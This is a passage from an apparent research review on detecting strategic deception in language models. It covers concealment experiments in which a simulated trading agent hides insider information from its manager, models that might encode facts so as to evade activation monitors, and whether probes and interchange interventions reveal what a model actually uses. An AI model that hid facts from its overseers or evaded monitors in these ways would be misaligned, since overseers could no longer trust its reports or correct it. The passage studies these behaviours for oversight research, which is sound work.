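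An internal variable that represents an aim may represent someone else's aim rather than the model's own. In *Language Models as Agent Models*, Andreas (2022) argues that a language model infers the communicative intentions, beliefs and goals of an agent likely to have written the preceding text, and that these representations then influence what the model writes. While continuing a spy novel, a model might represent a character's intention to hide something without hiding anything from its overseers. The variable counts as an intention to avoid flags only if it controls how the network encodes C, not just what the characters say.

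*Intention Collapse* (2026) uses "intention" much more broadly, defining a model's intention state as all its hidden representations just before it selects the first output token. Every model has such a state on every prompt, whether or not it is hiding anything, and the definition doesn't specify an outcome that the state aims at. *Before Agent Tells The Lie* (2026) finds that a model's activations before a decision can be used to predict whether it will later behave deceptively. Pushing the activations in a chosen direction made the model honest more often, although the strongest push also produced more invalid results. However, the labels came from observable behaviour, so the signals that predict deception could equally reflect a reflex, and the paper warns against treating them as direct evidence of intent.

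### Four mistaken inferences

Shkolnikov's (2026) preprint, *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, examines several steps in inferring a deceptive aim from deceptive behaviour. It starts with a program that flips two coins. One determines whether the program says it will trade on insider information, and the other determines whether it says it will admit this. A quarter of its statements describe a trade and a plan to hide it, but nothing in the program makes concealment more likely because of its effect on anyone. Shkolnikov identifies four mistakes that people can make about such examples.

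| Mistake | What researchers observe | What they wrongly infer |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | The model reports an earlier choice | It had made the choice before the question |
| Selection misattribution | The model outputs a falsehood | It preferred the falsehood to the truth |
| Utility misattribution | The model prefers a falsehood | It does so because misleading someone pays |
| Emergence misattribution | The model deceives when it pays | The strategy originated in the model |

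Shkolnikov ran experiments on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In the first experiment, the prompt listed ten options and told the model to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The software wrote that reply for the model, so the text, and therefore the model's internal state, was the same in every run. Any secret choice would also have been the same, yet the models' later answers were spread across the ten options. When the prompt instead stated that the secret choice was number 8, the models assigned that answer a probability of about 99.9%.

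Earlier researchers had seen a model's reported choice drift during a similar game and concluded that its belief was changing. In Shkolnikov's version, the drift almost disappeared once the prompt contained a choice. The argument doesn't rule out that a model leans towards one option in every game. But it shows that a model may only make a choice when asked to report one, so evidence of an earlier belief has to come from the activations before the question.

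The second experiment concerned preference. A model computes a probability for each possible next token, and a sampling rule then picks one. Shkolnikov showed the models an equipment log and asked whether it recorded more than a certain number of events. Sampling sometimes produced a false answer even though the model gave the true answer a higher probability. The sampling rule left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 states for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one in five answers sampled in those states was false. Someone who read only the outputs might have mistaken these accidents for lies.

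### Does the recipient's knowledge matter?

The other experiments use a stock-trading story. An automated trader called Alpha receives a confidential tip about a merger and buys shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. Shkolnikov measured the concealment preference, which is the probability of the concealing answer divided by the combined probability of the concealing and truthful answers. If the concealing answer has probability 0.6 and the truthful one 0.2, the concealment preference is 75%.

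In one version of the prompt, Amy knows only what Alpha reports about the origin of the trade. In the other, she has already seen the tip. Concealing the tip can mislead her only in the first version, and the answer doesn't affect Alpha's gains in either. Keeping Amy uninformed raised the preference for concealment by 33 percentage points for Gemma and by 13 for Qwen. This resembles a guarantee test with the outcome reversed, because Amy's knowledge guarantees that concealment will fail.

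The effect was much larger when the truthful answer was "Yes" (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than when it was "No" (8 points and 1 point). An example of a "No" question is Amy asking whether the merger had been unknown to Alpha before the announcement. One possible reason for the gap is that the sentence about Amy's knowledge makes "Yes" more likely whatever the question. This would increase the effect for one kind of question and reduce it equally for the other, so the average would be a fair estimate. If the wording matters in some other way, the average describes neither case. A follow-up experiment did not establish that a change in what Amy would believe explains the effect.

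Shkolnikov also told Alpha to maximise returns and varied whether concealment preserved or forfeited the gains. A model that pursued this objective should conceal less when concealment forfeits the gains. When the truthful answer was "Yes", the instruction raised Gemma's concealment preference by 12 points if concealment preserved the gains, but still by 3 points if it forfeited them. For Qwen the increases were 9 and 4 points. This suggests that the instruction triggered a style of behaviour that only partly followed the stated objective. The evidence is weak, however, because the models failed checks of whether they had registered the payoffs.

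In the last experiment, the prompt gave Alpha the objective of preserving the gains and explained that naming a confidential source would lose them. A second version also supplied the tactic of telling Amy that the trade came from public analysis. This raised the concealment preference by another 48 points for Gemma and 24 points for Qwen. If the models had worked out the tactic from the objective, the extra sentence should have made little difference. When they could reason first, most stated their answer before the measurement. After Shkolnikov cut the reasoning off before that point, the differences were still 36 and 29 points. Unlike the earlier experiments, this one had no preregistered plan.

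These experiments give only limited evidence about the models' internal variables. Output probabilities provide more information than a sampled answer, but Shkolnikov intervened on prompts and did not read or change activations. The result about Amy shows that something between the prompt and the output responds to her knowledge, but does not show where it is. Changing a prompt may also have several effects at once, as it did when Ward and colleagues told GPT-4 that a user already knew how to make an explosive. A researcher could swap a candidate representation of Amy's knowledge between the two versions and measure the concealment preference again. Because Amy reads text, the results do not show whether a model would change how it encodes a fact to avoid an interpretability monitor.

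Shkolnikov concludes that none of the experiments identifies a deceptive objective that belongs to the model, because the objective could have come from the prompt, the training data or the surrounding software. But everything in a trained network has causes in its training or its input, so if such causes disqualify an objective, no experiment on a language model could identify one that belongs to the model. The example of the flag-sensitive network suggests a less demanding standard, under which an objective belongs to a network if a variable inside the network guides its behaviour towards that objective, wherever the variable came from.

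### Thormann's internal markers

Thormann's paper in progress, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, develops a definition along these lines, replacing belief and desire with simpler states called g-beliefs and g-desires. A g-belief that p and a g-desire for q together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about q if p is true. They must also combine flexibly, so that changing either can change the behaviour. A thermostat with an adjustable target qualifies, because whether the heating comes on depends on both the measured temperature and the target, which can vary separately. An animal's alarm call does not qualify if the signal that a predator is near always triggers flight. The reflex network is like the alarm call, because its response to a monitor does not depend on a separate state that represents an aim.

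On Thormann's definition, a system strategically deceives someone if it causes them to g-believe something false while itself g-believing that it is false. The system must do this because it g-desires that they hold the false g-belief and g-believes that its behaviour will produce it.

The overseer can be the victim, but a linear probe with a fixed threshold cannot, because its score determines whether it flags and it has no separate g-desire. Even the flag-sensitive network does not meet the definition of strategic deception, since it represents whether a flag is possible and not what the overseer will believe. The definition is therefore much more demanding than the causal view of concealment, which does not require the network to represent the monitor at all.

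Thormann's main argument against behavioural definitions is that they can classify errors as deception. Suppose a language model has learned from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. When a user asks, the model says it exists and cites a forum. Thormann considers one definition under which a statement is deceptive if it tends to move people away from what they would believe with full information and enough time to think, and another that depends on whether the system can cause false beliefs because they serve its goals. Both can classify the answer as deceptive, although the model represents it as true.

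This objection does not apply to Sahbane and colleagues' definition, which is also based on behaviour but requires that the deceiver not believe the falsehood. If the model acts as though the emoji exists in every circumstance, it believes its own answer and does not deceive. Thormann's other argument is a stronger objection to their definition. Skilled deception may look exactly like honesty in every test an overseer can run, and a definition based on internal states at least indicates what to look for.

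Thormann also ties a state's function to its history. A state has a function if it exists because it was useful in training or because a designer intended it. This lets a g-belief malfunction, and so be false. But it brings back a problem with the dependence clause, because two identical networks with different histories could differ in whether they deceive. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) discusses how to explain what a network's internal states represent without appealing to such functions. An overseer who has only the finished network could more easily apply an account based on what a state does now.

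Thormann finds partial evidence for g-beliefs and g-desires in existing language models. In a 2024 study by Yang and others, models' activations differed between lying and honest conditions, and between true and false statements. Replacing late activations from the lying condition with ones from the honest condition led to honest answers. These results suggest that the models have separate states for the facts and for the instruction to lie. They do not show that the models lied because they represented what the listener would come to believe, and Thormann accepts that the evidence for this is insufficient.

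### Aims that may have no single variable

The proposal assumes that researchers can find the internal states that play the roles of belief and intent. "The model is trying to avoid a flag" is an intentional description, which explains behaviour by beliefs and aims, while "the third entry of the activation increases the output" is an algorithmic description. Nobody has a general account of how the two kinds of description relate, and they could relate in several ways.

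In the most convenient case, a belief or intention corresponds to a single variable. Many language models seem to have a direction in their activations that controls whether they refuse a request, and a monitor can read a decision to refuse from it. An aim to deceive might instead consist of several simpler states, such as a representation of the overseer and a prediction of what the overseer will do, each with its own variable. A model could also record the same fact in different ways depending on how a question is phrased. In the least convenient case, no variable corresponds to the aim. A chess program that searches through possible continuations can know that one move is better than another before any part of it records this judgement, because the knowledge lies in how the whole search works. An aim to deceive might be spread through a network's computation in the same way.

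According to Smith and colleagues, deception would be easiest to detect if some feature had to be active whenever a model lies or deceives. They observed in 2025 that models engaged in strategic deception mostly wrote out their intent and struggled to carry out complicated plans otherwise. The models therefore shared a mechanism, but a monitor could find it by reading their text. This finding is little help with models that can plan without writing their plans down, and overseers would most need an internal marker for those models.

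Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that methods for matching internal states to beliefs, desires and intentions are too fragile, and that interpretability should be based on behaviour. Williams and colleagues reject such a sharp contrast between studying internal states and studying behaviour. Researchers already discover what a component does by changing it and observing behaviour, and a network may have several useful decompositions instead of a single true one. On their view, a variable for "a flag is possible" has to support predictions and interventions well enough for the purpose at hand, but it need not be the one correct description of part of the network.

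Researchers can therefore find a marker for a particular state without a general theory. But a direction for refusal is weak evidence that an aim to deceive will also have one. Refusal is a single visible act, whereas strategic deception requires a model to track the facts, another party's beliefs and the likely effects of its own behaviour.

### An experiment to decide between them

Thormann proposes looking for activations that represent another agent acquiring a false belief, and checking whether they are present at the end of a deceptive answer. If intervening on these activations made the model worse at deceiving, this would suggest that the model used them as strategic deception requires. But a damaged model might deceive less well for many reasons, so swapping the activations and changing behaviour in a predicted direction would be better evidence.

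The guarantee test suggests such an experiment. Researchers would tell a model, in many wordings and on many topics, that a monitor of its activations either can or cannot raise a flag. They would then measure how well the monitor separates true from false answers in each case. Suppose the separation is 5 percentage points when the model is told that flags are possible and 85 when it is told that they are not. The model would then be encoding C as though it aimed to avoid flags.

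Next, the researchers would use half of the wordings and topics to search for a part of the activation that represents whether a flag is possible. On the other half, they would leave the prompt unchanged and replace only this part's value with its value from a run in which flags were impossible. If the separation rose from 5 points to about 80, the aim would have an internal marker that works in new circumstances, as Thormann's approach requires. If it stayed near 5 points, or rose only when the researchers replaced almost the whole activation, the result would favour the sceptics, because the intentional description would predict the model's behaviour without corresponding to any variable the researchers could find.

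The experiment would need controls. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau et al., 2025) compares research on scheming AI systems with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. Herbert Terrace's recordings of the chimpanzee Nim showed that the researchers had been unconsciously prompting the signs they hoped to see. A prompt about monitoring could similarly suggest secrecy to a model that would otherwise show no sign of it. To check for this, researchers could include prompts about a monitor that reads something irrelevant, such as spelling. They could also swap randomly chosen parts of the activation of the same size as the part being tested.

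They would also need to know whether their search can find a marker when one exists. To test this, they could train a second network to be flag-sensitive through a known variable and run the same search on it. A failed search in the original model would count against an internal marker only if the search succeeded in the second network. Even then, the original model could have a marker in a form that the search did not cover. If telling the model that no flag is possible did not change its encoding, the experiment would support neither side, because there would be no sign of an aim to locate.

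## Can interventions identify the representation a network uses?

Both the search for a marker of intent and the use clause of the causal definition require researchers to find a part of the activation, u, whose replacement changes the output in the way that changing the concept should. In a toy network, they can find u by inspection. A language model has far too many candidates to try by hand, so researchers use an algorithm to search for u, and the result depends on which candidates they allow.

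### Learning where to swap

The usual algorithm is distributed alignment search, which Geiger and other researchers introduced in 2023. The researcher first writes down a simple causal model with C as a variable and decides how many coordinates C may occupy, often just one. The algorithm then re-describes the activation in new coordinates by multiplying it by a matrix W, replaces the chosen coordinates of the base run with those of the source run, and translates the result back. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, give a formula equivalent to this one:

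new h = W⁻¹[(I − D)W h_base + D W h_source]

Here I is the identity matrix, and D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to replace and zeros everywhere else.

W starts out arbitrary, and most swaps fail at first. For each swap, the simple model provides the output the network should give, and the algorithm adjusts W in small steps to make that output more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed. The researcher then measures the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on swaps not used in the search.

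In the original method, W is a rotation, so a swap has to read and change a variable along the same direction. In the earlier network that adds three numbers, with N₁ = 2S + c and N₂ = S + 2c, the swap that worked read S from (2N₁ − N₂)/3 but changed it by moving the activation along (2, 1). The only direction whose reading doesn't depend on c is (2, −1), and swapping along it changes the output from 6 to 7.2 instead of 12. A search over rotations would therefore miss S, while a search over all invertible matrices, which Grant and colleagues allow, could find it.

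### Maps that can align anything

The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the alignment map to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any one-to-one function. They proved that one can then align any algorithm with any network so that every interchange intervention succeeds, under five assumptions:

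1. The possible inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them. This is true of text and digital images.
2. Different inputs always give different activations, at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible output has some activation that makes it the clear winner.
4. The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
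5. The network gives the correct output on every ordinary run.

These assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer (the architecture of most language models) with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail for models with very large vocabularies, but it seems to hold in practice.

The proof constructs the map one layer at a time. It assigns new coordinates to each activation that occurs on some run, chosen so that no two activations share a value in any coordinate. This is possible because there are only countably many such activations but uncountably many real numbers. The value of any single coordinate is then enough to identify the input, and so the value of every variable in the algorithm.

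After someone swaps a coordinate, it carries the serial number of the source, while the spare coordinate still carries that of the base. Together, the two serial numbers determine what the algorithm would output after the swap. If this combination of coordinates does not correspond to any activation yet, Sutter and colleagues are free to choose one, and they choose an unused activation that makes the network give that output. The swap therefore succeeds, but the network contributes very little, because the map is in effect a table of answers with an entry for every combination of base and source.

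The theorem shows that such a map exists, but not that anyone could learn it from data. To test this, Sutter and colleagues trained maps of increasing complexity, from rotations to multi-layer reversible neural networks. One task was the earlier problem of matching two pairs of objects, now using vectors of numbers as the objects and a small three-layer network. With linear maps, the IIA for the obvious algorithm fell substantially in the third layer, which suggests the network no longer stores the two comparisons there. With non-linear maps, the IIA was nearly perfect in every layer.

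They then tried networks with random weights. The most complex maps still reached an IIA of over 80%, while guessing would give about 50% if the two possible outputs are equally common. The theorem does not cover these networks, because they fail the task, so the experiment shows that the problem extends beyond the theorem's assumptions.

The results for language models were more extreme. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana. The proposed algorithm has one variable for the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map with eight layers aligned this algorithm almost perfectly with Pythia-410M before training and at every stage of it, but the model only started to learn the task around step 3,000. An IIA near 100% from such a map is therefore not evidence that the model uses the variable.

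### What this does to the definition of concealment

If a monitor misses C, someone might claim that the network uses C and that the monitor therefore has a blind spot. If any alignment map is allowed, they can support this claim just by writing an algorithm that reaches the right outputs by way of C. Under the theorem's assumptions, some u will then have an IIA of 100%. Almost any fact that the layer records could count as used, so the causal view would lose its advantage over the partition view.

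Restricting the search to linear maps creates the opposite problem. Suppose an activation has two entries. The first, h₁, is +1 for a question in English and −1 for one in French, and the two languages are equally common. The second, h₂, equals h₁ if the answer is false and −h₁ if it is true. The network replies in the language that h₁ indicates, and changes the subject if h₁ and h₂ have the same sign.

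C affects this network's behaviour, but no linear map gives an IIA of 100%. Replacing one linear coordinate always gets some swaps wrong, and replacing both changes the language as well. The coordinates h₁ and h₁ × h₂ would work on every swap, but the product is not linear. A monitor that scores only h₁ or only h₂ also gives no information about C, so an overseer who checks a linear monitor with a linear search may miss C both times. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies that found non-linear representations in trained networks.

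### Swaps through dormant pathways

Linear maps can also indicate a representation where there is none. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains this with a network that turns a number x into the activation (h₁, h₂, h₃) = (x, 0, x) and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The output does not depend on h₁. It would change if h₂ changed, but h₂ is always 0, so this pathway is dormant. All the information reaches the output through h₃.

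Let the base input be 1 and the source input be 5. Replacing h₃ changes the output from 1 to 5, as expected. But swapping along (1, 1, 0), which combines the ignored entry with the dormant one, gives the activation (3, 2, 1), and the output is also 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The inputs differ in h₁, and the swap transfers that difference to h₂, where it can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, because someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the network normally sends x along this direction. Parasite features arise in much the same way.

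Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small on the task with two names. Earlier researchers had traced how this model records which name comes first. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 write the information, and heads in later layers read it. A feed-forward layer between them seems to contribute little. Makelov and colleagues ran distributed alignment search on this layer and on the residual stream, which is the running total to which every layer adds its output. The table shows the percentage by which each swap reduced the log-odds of the correct name over the wrong one. Above 100%, the model usually gives the wrong name a higher probability.

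| What the swap replaces | Feed-forward layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that the search found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that later components ignore | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the residual stream, the three swaps have similar effects. In the feed-forward layer, removing the ignored part eliminates most of the effect, and replacing the whole activation makes the model slightly more confident in the correct name. Makelov and colleagues expect to find similar directions in any feed-forward layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

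Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about how networks represent information, and argue that removing the ignored part of a direction is an unsound test. In the toy network, replacing h₃ should pass this test if any intervention does, but it fails. Most of its direction, (0, 0, 1), lies in the part of the space that the output ignores. Removing that part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and swapping along this direction gives an output of only 1.8 instead of 5.

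This result depends on leaving the remaining vector at its reduced length. Wu and colleagues expected rescaling it to length 1 to make the drop larger, but in this network rescaling restores the output to 5. Rescaling also raises the output for the supposedly illusory direction from 2.6 to 5. Because the toy network has a single output, only one direction in its activation space affects that output, and the test cannot distinguish the good swap from the bad one.

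Wu and colleagues also point out that the direction in GPT-2's feed-forward layer had an IIA of only 4.2%, which they would interpret as finding nothing. They show that a change in log-odds can mislead, because a fall in the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 halves the log-odds without changing the prediction. But GPT-2's original odds are much higher, at about 33 to 1 on average in favour of the correct name. Cutting its log-odds by 46.7% would leave odds of roughly 6 to 1. That is a real effect, although it rarely changes the answer, and Makelov and colleagues note that three such components together would change it.

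This disagreement does not matter much for the use clause, because an IIA of 4.2% is far below any sensible cutoff. Even the direction in the residual stream, which both groups accept, reached only 70 to 75% and would fail a cutoff of 95%.

The stronger reply concerns what "illusion" means. Makelov and colleagues admit that they have no definition of the true explanation, and that one could describe the feed-forward layer as containing two useful directions whose effects normally cancel. They consider this unlikely, partly because they could find such directions even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. An overseer has a further reason to agree with them, because the use clause is supposed to explain what the network does on ordinary runs, and a pathway that carries nothing on those runs does not help explain that.

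### Activations that never occur naturally

The toy network never produces the activation (3, 2, 1) on its own, because h₂ is 0 for every input. Grant and colleagues show that swaps often create activations that a network doesn't produce naturally. Suppose the natural activations for some class fill a disc of radius r. A swap that combines the horizontal position of the rightmost point with the vertical position of the topmost point gives an activation r√2 from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues extend the proof to every shape except boxes with sides parallel to the coordinate axes. They also measured the activations that three popular methods produce, including a version of distributed alignment search. For all three, these activations were further from the natural activations than the natural activations were from each other.

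This is often harmless. If the next layer multiplies the activation by a weight matrix, any change that the matrix sends to zero has no effect on the rest of the computation. But whether a change is harmless depends on the researcher's claim. In the toy network, (3, 2, 1) and the natural activation (5, 0, 5) give the same output, so the difference doesn't matter for a claim about the output, but it does for a claim about which entries carry x. A monitor that reads h₂ would also respond to the swap but never to an ordinary run, much like the masked network's monitor when someone swaps h₁ alone.

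In the harmful cases, the unnatural activation activates a pathway that the network does not normally use. The output may then match the hypothesis's prediction only because of that pathway. The swap can also cause behaviour that the experiment doesn't measure, such as an unusual response to some later input.

Grant and colleagues reduce the divergence by making the search penalise swaps that produce activations further from natural ones. In a 7-billion-parameter language model, this lowered the divergence without making the swaps less accurate. On synthetic tasks, applying a version of the penalty only to the coordinates that matter made the swaps more accurate on unfamiliar inputs.

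### When a swap counts as an intervention on C

Overwriting an activation is a definite physical operation, but it is less clear when it changes only C. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald, 2025) illustrates the general problem with a conversation. Sofia believes A causes B, so she predicts setting B to 5 will not change A. Omar does something that makes B equal to 5, but this also changes A to 1. Sofia replies that he must have intervened on A as well. She accepts his next attempt, in which A keeps its usual distribution, and takes the result as proof that she was right.

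Sofia's claim could not have failed, because she counts an action as an intervention on B only if the result agrees with her model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, under this interpretation, every causal model that fits the ordinary data also passes every experiment. They also show that any interpretation with four seemingly desirable properties is circular in this way. Non-circular interpretations exist, but each lacks at least one of these properties. Scientists often rely on experimental protocols and background knowledge to decide what counts as an intervention.

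Distributed alignment search can involve similar circular reasoning. The algorithm looks for the swap that produces the outputs the simple model predicts, and the researcher then describes that swap as an intervention on C. If the swap had produced other outputs, the researcher could have said it swapped something else. The researcher avoids this circularity only by fixing the swap first and then making predictions that could turn out to be wrong.

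### Which repair answers which problem

Researchers could respond to these problems in at least four ways. None of them solves everything.

| Repair | Map too powerful | Non-linear encoding missed | Dormant pathway | Unnatural activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only linear maps, chosen in advance | Yes | No, causes it | No | No |
| Subtract the IIA of a random network | Partly | No | Only if just one layer is random | No |
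| Test on new kinds of input | Largely | No | No | No |
| Keep swaps near natural activations | No | No | Mostly | Yes |

The theorem does not apply if the maps are restricted to linear ones in advance, because a linear map cannot serve as a table of answers. There is also some evidence that linear maps are informative. In Sutter and colleagues' experiments on Pythia-410M, the IIA of linear maps rose roughly as the model's performance improved during training. They find this suggestive but can't turn it into a formal argument, and the IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy on the task. They recommend linear maps if a researcher has reason to expect a linear encoding. Otherwise, the researcher has to balance the map's complexity against its accuracy, and nobody has found a principled way to do so. The debate about probe complexity also ended without a settled answer.

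Subtracting a random network's IIA from the trained network's helps separate the map's contribution from the effect of training. If a map reaches 95% on a trained network and 80% on a random one, only the remaining 15 points can count as evidence about training. But if both networks reach 100%, the difference is zero whether or not the trained network uses C, so the test is inconclusive. A fully random network is also a poor control for dormant pathways, which need trained components before and after the layer. Randomising only the layer under study would be better. If the search still finds a direction that works, the layer's learned weights do not explain that result.

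Testing a map on new inputs can expose memorisation, provided the new inputs are different enough. Sutter and colleagues measured the IIA of over 80% on inputs that were not in the training data, so ordinary held-out data did not expose the problem. But when they tested the language models on names that had not appeared in training, the IIA of the non-linear map was low. Makelov and colleagues' second experiment, on factual recall, is weak by the same standard. They fitted a separate direction to each pair of facts, and Wu and colleagues object that such a direction would probably not work for any other facts. However, Makelov and colleagues tested their direction for the name task on new names, objects and sentence patterns, so generalisation does not rule out dormant pathways. Testing a fixed map on new inputs also helps with the circle, because the prediction can now fail.

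Keeping swaps near natural activations addresses dormant pathways more directly. In the toy network, this requirement excludes the swap along (1, 1, 0). Applied strictly, it also excludes replacing h₃ alone, which gives (1, 0, 5), and leaves only the swap along (1, 0, 1), which gives (5, 0, 5). The theorem still applies, though. If an output is the clear winner on some ordinary run, many activations extremely close to that run's activation give the same output, and an unrestricted map could use those for its table. The requirement also makes it harder to separate two facts that coincide on every ordinary run, because no natural activation separates them. Separating such facts is one of the main reasons to intervene.

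A reasonable standard would require researchers to fix a simple class of maps before the search, test the result on new kinds of input, check that the swapped activations are close to natural ones, and repeat the search with the layer's weights randomised. If a linear search finds nothing, they could try slightly more flexible maps under the same tests before concluding that the network does not use C.

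Even this would not always identify a single representation. Suppose the network that adds b and c first, with K₁ = a and K₂ = b + c, also has an idle neuron, K₃ = b. This network does not compute a + b at any step. But if a researcher replaces K₁ + K₃, which equals a + b, while holding K₂ − K₃ and K₃ fixed, the network gives the output that "add a and b first" predicts on all 64 swaps. This map is linear and works for any numbers. When the inputs are 0 or 1, 48 of the swaps also produce natural activations. Wu and colleagues accept such multiple descriptions as a consequence of linear algebra having no preferred coordinates.

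Some of this ambiguity does not affect whether something counts as a blind spot. Two good candidates for u give the same verdict because u does not appear in the reading clause, although they can still give different results for causal reading, as in the masked network. A false candidate is a more serious problem because it can make a fact that the network ignores look like a blind spot.

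## Do probes read what models use? The experimental evidence

Since at least 2020, researchers have compared what probes read with what trained networks use, mostly by deleting information. If a probe finds a concept in an activation, they can remove the information the probe relied on and check whether the model's outputs change. Deletion shows less than swapping, but it requires only a probe, not a simple causal model of the task.

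### Removing what a probe can read

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, asked which grammatical facts the language model BERT uses to predict words. For each fact, they trained a linear probe on BERT's activations, removed the directions it relied on, trained another probe on what was left, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than guessing the most common value. They then passed the cleaned activation to the part of BERT that predicts the word. Removing any direction can damage an activation, so they also removed the same number of random directions for comparison. The table gives four of their six results, as percentages.

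| Property | Probe accuracy | Guessing the most common value | Word prediction before removal | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, fine categories | 89.5 | 13.2 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse categories | 92.3 | 31.8 | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 94.0 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

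Probes could read both parts of speech and phrase boundaries from BERT, but only removing parts of speech hurt its predictions. Across all six properties, a probe's accuracy barely correlated with how much removing the property hurt BERT's predictions.

In these tests BERT could see the word it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as BERT's training does, removing information about phrase boundaries lowered accuracy by about 1 percentage point, slightly more than removing random directions did. These tests removed the information only from the activation that feeds the final prediction, and Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may process phrase boundaries at an earlier stage.

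Deleting the directions a probe reads can also fail to reveal what a model uses. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small two-layer models on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent bracket still open. Probes could estimate how many brackets were open at each point, but deleting the directions these probes used had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions of the task. When the researchers instead stopped the second layer from attending to the matching bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point when they blocked a random connection.

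The model probably does use the directions that encode the number of open brackets, even though deleting them changed nothing, because further interventions showed that they help the second layer work out where to attend. Successful probes and deletions that change nothing are both weak evidence about whether a network uses a concept.

Probe accuracy may not even show which layer to examine. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe with access to the whole activation reached its maximum accuracy at every layer of Chameleon-7B, a model that handles both text and images. The probe's accuracy therefore could not have shown that interventions had their largest effect at layer 5.

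### Splitting a truth probe into features

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a single probe into small parts and tested which of them influence a model's answers. They gave Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct factual statements, for example about cities or inventors, and told it to answer incorrectly, using only "True" or "False". Other researchers had designed the probe, which is linear, in 2024 to separate true statements from false ones. Even when the model was told to deceive, the probe had a 98% chance of scoring a random true statement higher than a random false one.

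To split the probe, Tiwari and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that other researchers had trained to rewrite the model's activations as sums of features. Each feature is a fixed direction, dᵢ, with a strength, fᵢ, that varies with the input. The autoencoder is called sparse because most strengths are zero on any given input. This one had 16,384 features. Replacing the activation with its sum of features also splits the probe's score into a sum:

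h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

w·h ≈ f₁(w·d₁) + f₂(w·d₂) + …

They ranked the features in two ways. The probe ranking used the size of w·dᵢ, which measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe's weights. The model ranking used the gradient, which measures how much a tiny change in the feature's strength would change the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings were only weakly related. They shared 12 of their top 100 features, compared with less than one expected by chance. The shared proportion was similar for shorter and longer lists, and the rank correlation was 0.10.

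Tiwari and colleagues then removed groups of features from the activation and let the model finish its answer. Removing 16 features near the top of both rankings flipped 13% of answers, and removing 54 flipped 27%. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Removing the probe-only features had the larger effect on the probe's own score, with a relative shift of 0.24 compared with 0.05 for the shared features. The model still answered "True" or "False" every time, so the deletions had not simply broken it.

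These results suggest that the probe, like the monitor in the copied network, reads one part of the activation while the output depends on another. But the probe ranking ignores how strongly each feature is active. For example, a feature with an alignment of 0.9 and a typical strength of 0.1 adds only 0.09 to the score, yet it ranks above a feature with an alignment of 0.3 and a typical strength of 5, which adds 1.5.

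Tiwari and colleagues corrected for this by training a selection rule to reproduce the probe's score from as few features as possible. The table compares the rule's top 16 features with other groups of 16.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selected by alignment and strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Highest in the probe ranking | 6.1% | 0.16 |
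| Highest in the model ranking | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

The features that contribute most to the probe's score also have the largest effect on the answers. Removing the probe's entire direction flipped 18.1% of answers, so the probe does read something that influences the model. The experiments show that a probe's weights alone do not reveal which of the features it reads matter to the model, which is a smaller gap between probe and model than the paper's title suggests. When the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the difference between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12.2% against 8.5%.

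### What the flipped answers mean

Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. Across 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way. The share of factually correct answers fell from 40% to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues explain that the shared features supply evidence for "True", so removing them pushes the model towards "False" whether or not the statement is true.

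This effect is less one-sided than it appears from the counts, because the model originally answered "True" to 710 of the 800 statements. The deletion flipped 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" ones.

The direction of the effect is also unexpected if the model lies by recalling the truth and reversing it. Such a model would answer "False" when it represents a statement as true, so removing its evidence of truth should make "True" more likely, but the deletion made it less likely. The shared features may therefore push the model directly towards answering "True", instead of supplying the truth that it reverses.

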